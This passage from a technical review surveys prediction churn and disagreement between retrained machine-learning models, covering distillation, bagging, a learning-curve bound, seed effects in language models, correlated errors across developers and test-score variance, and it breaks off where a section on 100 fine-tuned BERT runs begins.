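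### Predicting which answers will get worse

If developers could tell which answers an update is likely to break, they could send those questions to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu scored possible warning signs by the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip (a right answer that the update made wrong) looks riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so guessing would score 0.5.

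On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence in its answer was a good indicator of which answers had flipped from right to wrong, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85, when it was already known which questions the old model got right. Without this knowledge, the scores fell to 0.59–0.63. The new model is often wrong when its confidence is low, but the old model was also wrong on many of those questions, so they don't count as flips.

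Confidence was less useful for programs and harder mathematics, where a fluent answer can contain one fatal mistake. There it often helped to add the likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new answer is under the new model than under the old one:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y_t)\big],$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the new answer. On MBPP, adding drift to confidence raised the score by 0.02 to 0.10 for four of the five updates and lowered it slightly for the other. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

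The old model's confidence scored 0.74–0.84 as a predictor of which answers an update would break on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.44–0.64 on HumanEval. The old model had written many of the broken programs confidently.

Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. For the Qwen2 update on school mathematics, choosing by low confidence recovered 40% of the negative flips. For the Llama update on MBPP, choosing by drift recovered 31%, but accuracy stayed the same because the old model also missed some questions that the new one had right. Only the Gemma update on HumanEval showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems), and the researchers chose the signal after seeing the results.

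### Training the new model toward the old one

The most direct way to limit churn is to include the old model in the training of the new one. Cormier and colleagues do this by changing the training labels. In their two-class setting, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the old model gives a number $f(x)$ whose sign is its prediction. The new model learns to predict

$$\tilde y = \begin{cases} \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if the old model was right,}\\ \varepsilon\, y & \text{if it was wrong,}\end{cases}$$

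where $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are between 0 and 1. With both at 0.5, a positive example to which the old model gave 0.6 gets the target 0.8. If the old model gave it −0.4, the target is 0.5, so the new model still learns the correct answer but with less force.

They also prepare the first model for future updates. Before launch, they train a chain of 30 models. Each learns from a random 80% of the data, with a few input features missing, and is pulled toward the model before it. They launch the last model in the chain, and when real new data arrive, they train its successor toward it in the same way.

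Cormier and colleagues tested this on three datasets with three older kinds of classifier, none of them neural networks. The updates added 1,000 or 2,000 training examples and several features. Changing the labels reduced churn by 14–46%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. Adding the chain gave similar reductions on average but required training 30 extra models.

Distillation is simpler. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, mix the old model's probabilities $g(x)$ with the true label for every training example, including those the old model got wrong. If $e_y$ assigns a probability of 1 to the true label, the target is

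$$\lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\, g(x).$$

They show that this is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary loss while keeping churn below a fixed limit. For this purpose they measure churn by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities $h(x)$ are from the old ones, since changed labels are hard to optimize directly. The main step is short. A standard way to enforce a limit is to add a penalty $\mu$ times the limited quantity to the loss. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on $h$, the sum is

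$$-\mathbb{E}\sum_k \big(e_{y,k} + \mu\, g_k(x)\big)\log h_k(x).$$

Dividing by $1+\mu$ turns this into the ordinary loss with the mixed target above, where $\lambda = 1/(1+\mu)$. A stricter limit on churn requires a larger penalty $\mu$ and so a smaller $\lambda$, which gives the old model more weight. The full guarantee assumes that any blend of two allowed classifiers is also allowed. This isn't true of networks of a fixed size, so the result motivates using the method on them but doesn't prove that the guarantee holds.

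In the main experiments, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on those plus 1,000 more. They averaged the results over 100 repetitions. For each method, they report the lowest churn it achieved while being at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. The table shows some of the results. "Modified labels" is a version of Cormier and colleagues' method that works with any number of classes.

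| Data | Ordinary retraining | Codistillation | Modified labels | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 44.6% | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| SVHN house numbers | 32.1% | 26.0% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| Pictures of clothing | 18.5% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| Electricity market | 18.2% | 14.9% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Census records | 6.3% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 4.4% |

Distillation reduced churn by 30–50% in these cases, where churn started very high because the training sets were tiny. Its advantage was smaller in some other settings. With convolutional networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and handwritten-character datasets, it was the best method in 84% of combinations of dataset and network.

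Copying the old model even where it was wrong works better than using the true label there. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues point out that a model can be "wrong" about an image that is ambiguous. If it gives two classes almost equal probabilities and the correct label is the one it ranked slightly lower, its probabilities may still be good, and replacing them with the label loses information.

This takes little extra work. A developer runs the old model once on the training data and tries several values of $\lambda$. The deployed model is no larger than before.

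### Making new runs agree with each other

A new product has no old model to copy, and a team may not want to tie itself to one. Codistillation instead makes the training procedure itself more repeatable. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training through Online Distillation*, describe it as follows:

1. Start several copies of a network from different random weights.
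2. Train them separately for a while, so that they don't become alike too early.
3. Then add a term to each copy's loss that rewards it for matching the average prediction of the others.
4. Deploy one copy and discard the rest.

Each copy learns from something close to an ensemble, and an ensemble's predictions vary less between training runs. The deployed model takes no more compute to run than a single network, though training needs a machine, or a group of machines, for every copy. The copies need to exchange weights only rarely, because predictions that are many steps out of date work almost as well as fresh ones. Anil and colleagues report that codistillation reduces churn between retrained models. In the table above, where the task was to match one particular old model, it helped much less than distillation, probably because the copies learned to agree with each other and took only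 their starting weights from the old model.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues combined a variant of codistillation with a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalizes spread-out probabilities. More concentrated probabilities have wider margins, so small differences between runs are less likely to flip a label, according to the paper's margin bound. The regularizer may worsen calibration, since networks are often overconfident already.

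### Why seed ensembles didn't help in chemistry

Averaging several runs is an older remedy that works well when two versions differ only in their seed. In the chemistry study, however, ensembles of five networks with different seeds changed churn by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine datasets. Bagging, which trained each of five networks on a different bootstrap sample, reduced churn by 40–54% on all nine without a loss of accuracy. The table gives churn for five of the datasets.

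| Prediction task | One network | Five seeds, one sample | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver damage from drugs | 16.8% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| Blocking the BACE enzyme | 16.1% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| Heat resistance of porous materials | 21.8% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 8.0% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Causing mutations | 15.2% | 14.6% | 8.0% |

The reason is that averaging removes only the variation that differs among the members. For a given input, let $V_{\text{data}}$ be the variance of the prediction that comes from the choice of training sample, and $V_{\text{seed}}$ the variance that remains among seeds once the sample is fixed. For an average of $K$ networks,

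$$\text{different seeds, one sample:}\quad V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{K},$$
$$\text{different samples:}\quad \frac{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{seed}}}{K}.$$

If all members of a seed ensemble learn from the same unusual sample, they all pick up its peculiarities, and averaging their predictions doesn't remove them. A seed ensemble can reduce only the churn caused by differences between seeds. Seeds apparently mattered more for the porous materials, where churn fell by 4.6 points.

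The second formula can be tested on the three datasets where Prastalo and Jablonka predicted a number, such as how well a substance dissolves. The typical distance between two predictions is proportional to the square root of the variance, so averaging two networks should reduce that distance by $1 - 1/\sqrt2$, or 29%, and averaging five should reduce it by 55%. The measured reductions were 29–32% for two networks and 55–58% for five.

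But this close match also points to a weakness in the comparison. The researchers drew all the bootstrap samples for bagging from the full training set, while each seed ensemble was trained on just one sample. Five samples contain about 99% of the distinct training examples, so any two bagged ensembles were trained on almost the same data. With enough members, the bagged ensembles would become identical. A real update adds examples that weren't in the old model's training data, and bagging can't average away their effect. The 40–54% reduction therefore probably overstates the benefit in production. A fairer test would give each ensemble one sample and draw its members' bootstraps from that sample.

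Bagging with five members also takes five times the computation, for training and for every prediction. Prastalo and Jablonka propose twin-bootstrap, which takes less computation. It trains two networks on different bootstrap samples, penalizes differences between their predictions, and averages the two predictions. It reduced churn by a median of 65%. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points for the porous materials.

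On 11 datasets, they also varied how much data the two networks shared. Churn fell by an average of 10.1 percentage points when the networks had no examples in common, 7.7 when they had separate bootstrap samples, and 5.3 when they had the same sample. The last reduction can't come from averaging over samples, since both networks had the same one. The penalty itself must make the networks less sensitive to their data, presumably by making them less likely to learn details that would differ between runs. With no shared examples, accuracy fell by more than five points on two datasets.

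A team that can do only one extra training run can use it to find the unstable predictions instead of removing them. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test examples by how much two retrained networks differed on them. The 30% with the largest differences contained 48–83% of all label changes among ten retrainings, depending on the dataset.

### A guarantee from the learning curve

All these remedies change the training procedure. Eaton and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, ask when ordinary training produces models that agree anyway, even if each has its own fresh training data. Their measure of disagreement is the expected squared difference between two predicted numbers:

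$$D(f_1,f_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_1(X)-f_2(X))^2\big].$$

The proof rests on the identity that explains why ensembles work, read in the opposite direction. Let $\bar f$ be the average of the two models, and $\text{MSE}$ the mean squared error. Then

$$D(f_1,f_2) = 2\,\big[\text{MSE}(f_1) + \text{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\text{MSE}(\bar f)\big].$$

In the earlier example, two networks predict 4 and 8 when the truth is 5. The formula gives $2\,(1 + 9 - 2) = 16$, which is the squared difference between 4 and 8. Two models can therefore disagree a lot only if averaging their predictions would reduce the error a lot.

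The next step is the anchoring that gives the paper its title. Suppose the average belongs to some set of models $\mathcal H$, and the best model in that set has an error of $R(\mathcal H)$. The average can't do better than the best, so

$$D(f_1,f_2) \le 2\,\big[\text{MSE}(f_1) - R(\mathcal H)\big] + 2\,\big[\text{MSE}(f_2) - R(\mathcal H)\big].$$

Nobody has to build the average or find the best model. If both models are nearly as good as anything in $\mathcal H$, they must nearly agree, however large their errors are. What remains is to find a suitable set for each training method, and Eaton and colleagues do this for four:

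- **Stacking** trains $k$ models separately and combines their predictions by linear regression. The average of two such combinations is a combination of $2k$ models. The expected disagreement is at most $4(R_k - R_{2k})$, where $R_k$ is the expected error with $k$ models.
- **Gradient boosting** builds a sum of many small models, adding one at a time to correct the remaining error. The average of two sums is another sum of the same kind, so the best possible sum can serve as the anchor. If every step finds the best addition, disagreement is at most $32\tau^2/k$ after $k$ steps, where $\tau$ is the total weight that the best sum needs.
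- **Neural networks** with $n$ hidden units can be placed side by side to form a network with $2n$ units that computes their average. The search must cover all architectures of that size.
- **Regression trees** of depth $d$ can be joined, one below the other, into a tree of depth $2d$.

For networks and trees, the bound has the same form as for stacking, with an allowance $\epsilon$ for imperfect training:

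$$D(f_1,f_2) \le 4\,(R_n - R_{2n} + \epsilon).$$

Practitioners can therefore plot error against model size and choose a size at which doubling it would reduce the error only slightly. The factor of 4 can't be improved in general, since Eaton and colleagues construct cases of stacking that come arbitrarily close to it.

If labels lie between 0 and 1, error can't fall by more than 0.01 at each of 100 successive doublings of model size, so at some size up to $2^{100}$, doubling the model must lower error by at most 0.01. That limit is far too large to be useful. In practice, error often falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is model size, and the bound on disagreement shrinks at the same rate. Eaton and colleagues give 0.05 to 0.5 as typical values of $\gamma$ for large networks. Halving the bound takes a network four times as large if $\gamma$ is 0.5, but about a million times as large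 if it is 0.05.

The allowance $\epsilon$ matters most for small datasets. It measures how much worse a trained model performs on the whole population than the best model of its size. A network trained on a few hundred molecules can fit them perfectly and still perform much worse than the best model on the whole population, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for the chemistry tasks.

It also doesn't directly limit how many labels change. Suppose two models estimate the probability of "yes", and the mean squared difference between their estimates is $D = 0.004$. Where both estimates are at least 0.1 away from 0.5, the label changes only if they differ by at least 0.2, which can happen on at most $0.004/0.2^2 = 10\%$ of all inputs. Where the estimates are closer to 0.5, even a tiny difference can change the label.

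### Does less churn mean better answers?

A method can reduce churn by improving the new model, suppressing harmless changes or preserving old mistakes, and the churn rate doesn't distinguish between them. As Prastalo and Jablonka put it, "a stably wrong model looks identical to a stably right one". In one of their experiments, they applied twin-bootstrap to a network that takes molecular graphs as input, using a penalty that had worked for a simpler network. Churn on BACE fell from 23.0% to 7.1%, but accuracy fell from 74.2% to 58.2%. Always giving the more common answer would have been right about 56% of the time, with no churn. A penalty 30 times weaker preserved accuracy and still halved churn.

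Distillation can pass on specific mistakes. Suppose the old model gives a photograph of a cat 30% cat and 70% dog. If the true label has weight $\lambda = 0.5$, the new target is 65% cat, and the new model learns the right answer. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the target is 44% cat and 56% dog, and the new model learns to repeat the error. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues accept only models that are at least as accurate as ordinary retraining, which protects overall accuracy but not every input. At equal accuracy, a new model with lower churn has fewer negative flips or new wrong labels, but it also keeps more of the old model's errors.

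The experiments of Cormier and colleagues show the same trade-off in the ratio of wins to negative flips. Training toward the old model raised this ratio in six of nine cases. For one classifier of Twitter topics, the ratio rose from 1.35 to 1.77, and the chance that 100 labeled disagreements would confirm the improvement rose from 42% to 87%. For another classifier on the same data, the method reduced churn by 14%, but mostly by removing wins, so the ratio fell from 1.35 to 1.15 and the chance of confirming the improvement fell from 42% to 16%.

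High churn isn't always harmful either. Prastalo and Jablonka listed the ten molecules that each retrained network scored as most likely to cause mutations. Two such lists shared fewer than one molecule on average, yet about nine of the ten molecules on each list did cause mutations. Either list would do for a chemist who needs a few mutagenic molecules to study, but not for one who wants to know whether a particular molecule belongs on the list, because a molecule on one list would usually be missing from the other.

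## Do larger and pretrained models disagree less?

Many of the experiments so far used image classifiers trained from random weights. Language models are usually much larger, and most people use versions that developers have fine-tuned from a pretrained model. Either difference could make separate runs more alike.

When language models answer multiple-choice questions, the disagreement rate works as it does for image classifiers. But a language model's basic output is a probability for every token that could come next, so one can also compare the full distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two runs give token $s$ the probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$, it is

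$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

Suppose that only "mat" and "floor" could follow "The cat sat on the". One run gives them 80% and 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.230 - 0.139 = 0.092.$$

Both runs rank "mat" first, so the disagreement rate would miss this difference.

### How runs converge and diverge during pretraining

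Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used this measure to follow separate runs through pretraining. Their models come from a set that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe in *PolyPythias*, with ten runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Fehlauer and colleagues took five seeds per size and compared their predictions for 4,662 tokens of held-out text, at checkpoints from step 0 to step 128,000. They found four phases:

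1. **Up to about step 16**, every run gives all tokens nearly the same probability, so the runs are similar and barely change.
2. **From step 16 to 256**, the runs become much more alike. Each learns how common every token is and predicts accordingly, whatever the context.
3. **From step 256 to 2,000**, the runs quickly move apart as they begin to use the context.
4. **After step 2,000**, they slowly become more alike again.

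The loss fell throughout, even while the runs' predictions were becoming less alike. This is possible because predictions can improve in different ways. Suppose that the true probabilities of three tokens are 80%, 10% and 10%, and two runs start by giving each token a probability of one third. Later, one run gives 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other gives 60%, 10% and 30%. Each run's expected loss has fallen from 1.10 to 0.76, but the divergence between the runs has risen from 0 to 0.22.

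Larger models reconverged faster in the last phase. The smallest models hardly reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had been at step 0. The phase began around the time the models learned to use much earlier parts of a text, an ability that researchers associate with components called induction heads. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these components may also stabilize training, but the only evidence for this is that the two events coincide.

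The runs' predictions for common tokens stayed fairly similar even in the third phase. Their predictions for rare tokens diverged sharply and ended further apart than at step 0. Predictions also converged better for function words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each run trains on few examples of a rare word, so its predictions for that word presumably depend more on chance.

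The pattern was broadly the same on a grammar test. The last two phases also appeared in a set of BERT models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, but those models had no checkpoints early enough to show the earlier phases. The learning rate rises during the first steps of training, which may have influenced the early phases.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares all 50 runs by how much attention they give to each part of a document. The agreement between one run and the average of the other nine of the same size rose from 0.78 at 14 million weights to 0.95 at 160 million, then leveled off, at 0.94 for 410 million. This is only indirect evidence about prediction disagreement, because two runs can attend to the same words and still predict different ones.

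### Fine-tuning adds disagreement of its own

Larger models may become more alike in pretraining but still disagree on a task as often as smaller ones. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds per size, then fine-tuned each model five times. The table shows their results on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They divide the error into components, and each test error in the table is the sum of those components.

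| Model | Test error | Disagreement, same pretraining run | Disagreement, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini (4 layers) | 25.6% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Small (4 wider layers) | 23.2% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Medium (8 layers) | 21.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Base (12 layers) | 18.7% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Large (24 layers) | 16.1% | 8.6% | 10.1% |

Test error fell by more than a third from Mini to Large, but disagreement between fully separate runs fell by only about a twentieth, so disagreement rose from 42% to 63% of test error. The errors that disappeared were mostly ones the runs had in common.

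These results are compatible with those of Fehlauer and colleagues. Using a different pretraining run added 3.5 percentage points of disagreement for Mini and 1.5 for Large, so pretraining became more repeatable with size. But the disagreement from fine-tuning alone grew, which canceled most of the benefit.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) compared fine-tuned models that started from the same pretrained checkpoint with models that didn't, using 25 pretraining runs of BERT-Base. On MNLI, models disagreed on 6.4% of examples if they came from the same pretraining run and 9.9% if they didn't. The rates were 2.9% and 4.4% for judging the sentiment of film reviews, and 25.7% and 27.0% on RTE, a task similar to MNLI. The gap was widest, at 11.7% and 18.1%, on examples designed to mislead models that rely on overlapping words. A shared checkpoint therefore removed between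 a twentieth and about a third of the disagreement, and fine-tuning alone was enough to produce the rest.

A shared checkpoint has a clearer effect on where models end up in weight space. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end in the same basin, which limits the diversity of an ensemble. Pushing the models out of the basin made the ensembles worse, because they lost the benefits of pretraining. The finding that the models share a basin fits Kwok and colleagues' perturbation experiments on pretrained image networks.

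### Stable scores with unstable answers

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They measured variation in average scores separately from variation in individual answers. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement rate |
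|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does this sentence answer the question? | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
| MultiRC: is this a correct answer about the passage? | 79.0% | 12.21 | 23.8% |
| COPA: which cause or effect is more plausible? | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% |

On QNLI and BoolQ, the disagreement rate was about 20 times the standard deviation of accuracy. A developer who saw only the scores would have thought the runs were almost interchangeable. On MultiRC and COPA, the scores were unstable. Some of those runs probably failed to learn the task, which would also raise the disagreement rate.

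The paper opens with a more extreme, hypothetical example in which two models are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their predictions. This is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, because two models that are each wrong on 40% of inputs can disagree on at most 80% of them.

The measured result for MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases, also seems to contain a mistake. The paper reports an average accuracy of 90.34%, with both runs in a pair right on only 52.33% of examples. At that accuracy, both must be right on at least 80.7%, so the MRPC result can't support the paper's claim that stable scores can hide unstable answers, though the QNLI and BoolQ results do.

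### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies usually differ in much more than their seeds, so they might make different mistakes. Raw agreement is a poor test of this because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors agree on at least 81% of questions. At 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%.

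They therefore subtract the agreement that one would expect by chance. For questions with $K$ options and models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, a simple version of their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - c}{1-c}, \qquad c = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{K-1}.$$

The second part of $c$ is the chance that both models are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. Suppose two models with 90% accuracy agree on 88% of four-option questions. Chance alone would give 81.3% agreement, so $\kappa$ is 0.36. Two models with 50% accuracy that agree on 60% of the questions have a $\kappa$ of 0.40, because chance would give only 33.3%. The second pair agrees less often but is slightly more alike after adjusting for accuracy. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

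Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models on Helm and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard, both public collections of test results.

| Collection | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
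| Helm | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, nearly every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after controlling for shared developers and, on Hugging Face, shared architectures and other features. According to a regression for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure is about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

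Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure of similarity. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups.

Shared errors inflate a model's score when another model grades it, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it chose the same one. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company.

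Neither study establishes that accurate models share more misconceptions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a capable model may rule out the implausible ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 questions, and two models give the same correct answer to each, which the key marks as an error. If two weak models also both miss 300 other questions and choose the same wrong answer on half, they match on 180 of 330 marked errors, or 55%. If two strong models both miss only 30 other questions and match on half, they match on 45 of 60, or 75%. The strong models look more alike only because the faulty questions make up more of their marked errors.

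### Newer evidence on shared errors

Several studies from 2026 tested how much independent information a group of models provides. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors. Most of the tests used sentence pairs like those in MNLI.

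*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines how often all of the models in a group fail on the same question. If this happens on 10% of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 90% of the time. Across 67 models, these joint failures were far more common on open-ended mathematics and programming tasks than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. They almost never occurred on multiple-choice tests, where at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly. The same difficult science questions produced joint failures when they were open-ended but not when they were multiple-choice.

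Evidence from forecasting is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Since all three models face the same outcomes, their errors would correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. For example, if two forecasters independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of about 0.86.

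### Does scale or shared training make models alike?

One common explanation for why capable models resemble each other is that scale brings them closer to a single best solution, however they were trained. Another is that developers use much of the same text and often start from the same checkpoints. Comparisons between released models can't easily separate these explanations, because size, data, architecture and fine-tuning all change at once.

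Repeating training at several model sizes is the best way to isolate the effect of scale. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments, no run started from another's weights, so the larger models' greater similarity can't come from a shared checkpoint. But all the runs learned from the same text, so they may have converged on that text's peculiarities instead of the best possible predictions.

To test a shared checkpoint, one can keep the size fixed and compare models fine-tuned from one pretraining run with models fine-tuned from several. The BERT experiments did this and found a real but moderate effect. For newer models, comparing pairs within and across families is a rougher version of the same test. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did this with 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion weights. They trained simple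 classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

With one kind of classifier, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With another, it was 0.42 and 0.35. Most of the correlation therefore remained when the models came from different families. If both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Independent errors at the same rates would give 4%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would give 4.2%. In the actual data, shared acceptance was similar within and across families, at 9.8% and 8.9% for the first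 classifier and 8.4% and 8.9% for the second.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained language models with three architectures, using six seeds for each: the transformer, which most current language models use, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. The models had 130 to 169 million weights, and matching runs used the same text in the same order. From training step 80 onward, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures.

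This suggests that the data matter more than the architecture, but a high correlation is easy to reach on this test because any model finds common words easier to predict than rare ones. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The high correlation also began at a stage when the models in Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments had learned little beyond word frequencies. Training lasted only 4,000 steps, which left little time for any later reconvergence.

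Scale probably makes pretraining runs on the same data more alike, at least up to 410 million weights. The largest model that Gorbett and colleagues tested is about a thousand times bigger, and no comparable sets of reruns exist at that size to show whether the trend continues. A shared checkpoint explains part of the similarity between related models, but too little to account for the errors that models from different families share. Shared data remain a plausible cause of those errors.

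One could measure how much the training data affect disagreement by training models of several sizes from scratch, some on the same text and others on separate collections. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with small image networks, which disagreed somewhat less when they were trained on the same images. But the separate training sets came from one collection, so the experiment may understate how much models trained on data from different sources would disagree.

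## How much do the training data leave undetermined?

If two runs learn from the same data but label an input differently, the data and the training recipe don't determine the label. There is good evidence for two explanations. The differences may be scattered mistakes that cancel out over many inputs, in which case they may matter very little. The runs may also have learned different rules that work equally well on the test set but give different results elsewhere.

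### Lucky seeds don't stay lucky

The best evidence that disagreement is mostly harmless comes from Jordan, who in 2023 trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the networks had an average accuracy of 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst. Some networks exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average, so a developer might be tempted to train many networks and keep the best one.

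Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves to see whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. But when networks were trained for only four epochs, those that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

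Jordan also checked whether a network's mistakes on different images are correlated. For example, 36.2% of the networks labeled one image correctly, and 60.7% labeled another correctly. If the two results were independent, 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. The actual rate differed from the expected one by more than two percentage points for only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images. This is compatible with the finding that separate runs share many errors, because some images are hard for every run, but a network that misses one hard image is no more likely than other networks to miss another.

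### Why test scores vary when accuracy hardly does

Let $e_i$ be the probability that a fresh run mislabels test image $i$. A network's measured test error is the number of mistakes divided by the number of images $n$. If mistakes on different images are independent, their variances add up, so

$$\text{variance of test error} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i).$$

For the 64-epoch runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality between the networks. From it, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points. For four-epoch runs, the same estimate is 0.52 points.

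With two classes, the formula becomes simpler. Suppose a share $q$ of runs assigns an image to class 0. A run mislabels it with probability $1-q$ if class 0 is correct and $q$ if it isn't, so $e_i(1-e_i)$ equals $q(1-q)$ either way. If the runs' votes are calibrated, the average error on images with that vote share is $2q(1-q)$, as in the proof by Jiang and colleagues. The variance per image is therefore half the test error, and

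$$\text{variance of test error} \approx \frac{\text{test error}}{2n}.$$

For 10,000 images and a test error of 10%, the variance is $0.1/20{,}000 = 0.000005$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.0022, or 0.22 points. Two equally good networks can easily differ by 0.3 points on such a test. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The predictions matched the measurements closely ($R^2 = 0.996$).

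The spread of test scores can also be calculated from disagreement, without assuming calibration. For any number of classes, $2e_i(1-e_i)$ is the probability that exactly one of two runs gets image $i$ right. The variance of the test error is therefore the share of images that exactly one run gets right, divided by $2n$. That share was about 4.9% for the CIFAR-10 networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, which gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan measured 0.15 points for networks of similar accuracy.

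Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, repeated the measurement with a much faster recipe, using 10,000 runs for each of six settings. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.16 percentage points across runs, while the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.02 to 0.04 points. The runs lasted at most 20 epochs, so a recipe that learns quickly can produce networks with nearly equal true accuracy without long training.

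### One hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found much larger differences when they tested language models on unusual sentences. They fine-tuned BERT-Base 100 times on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data.

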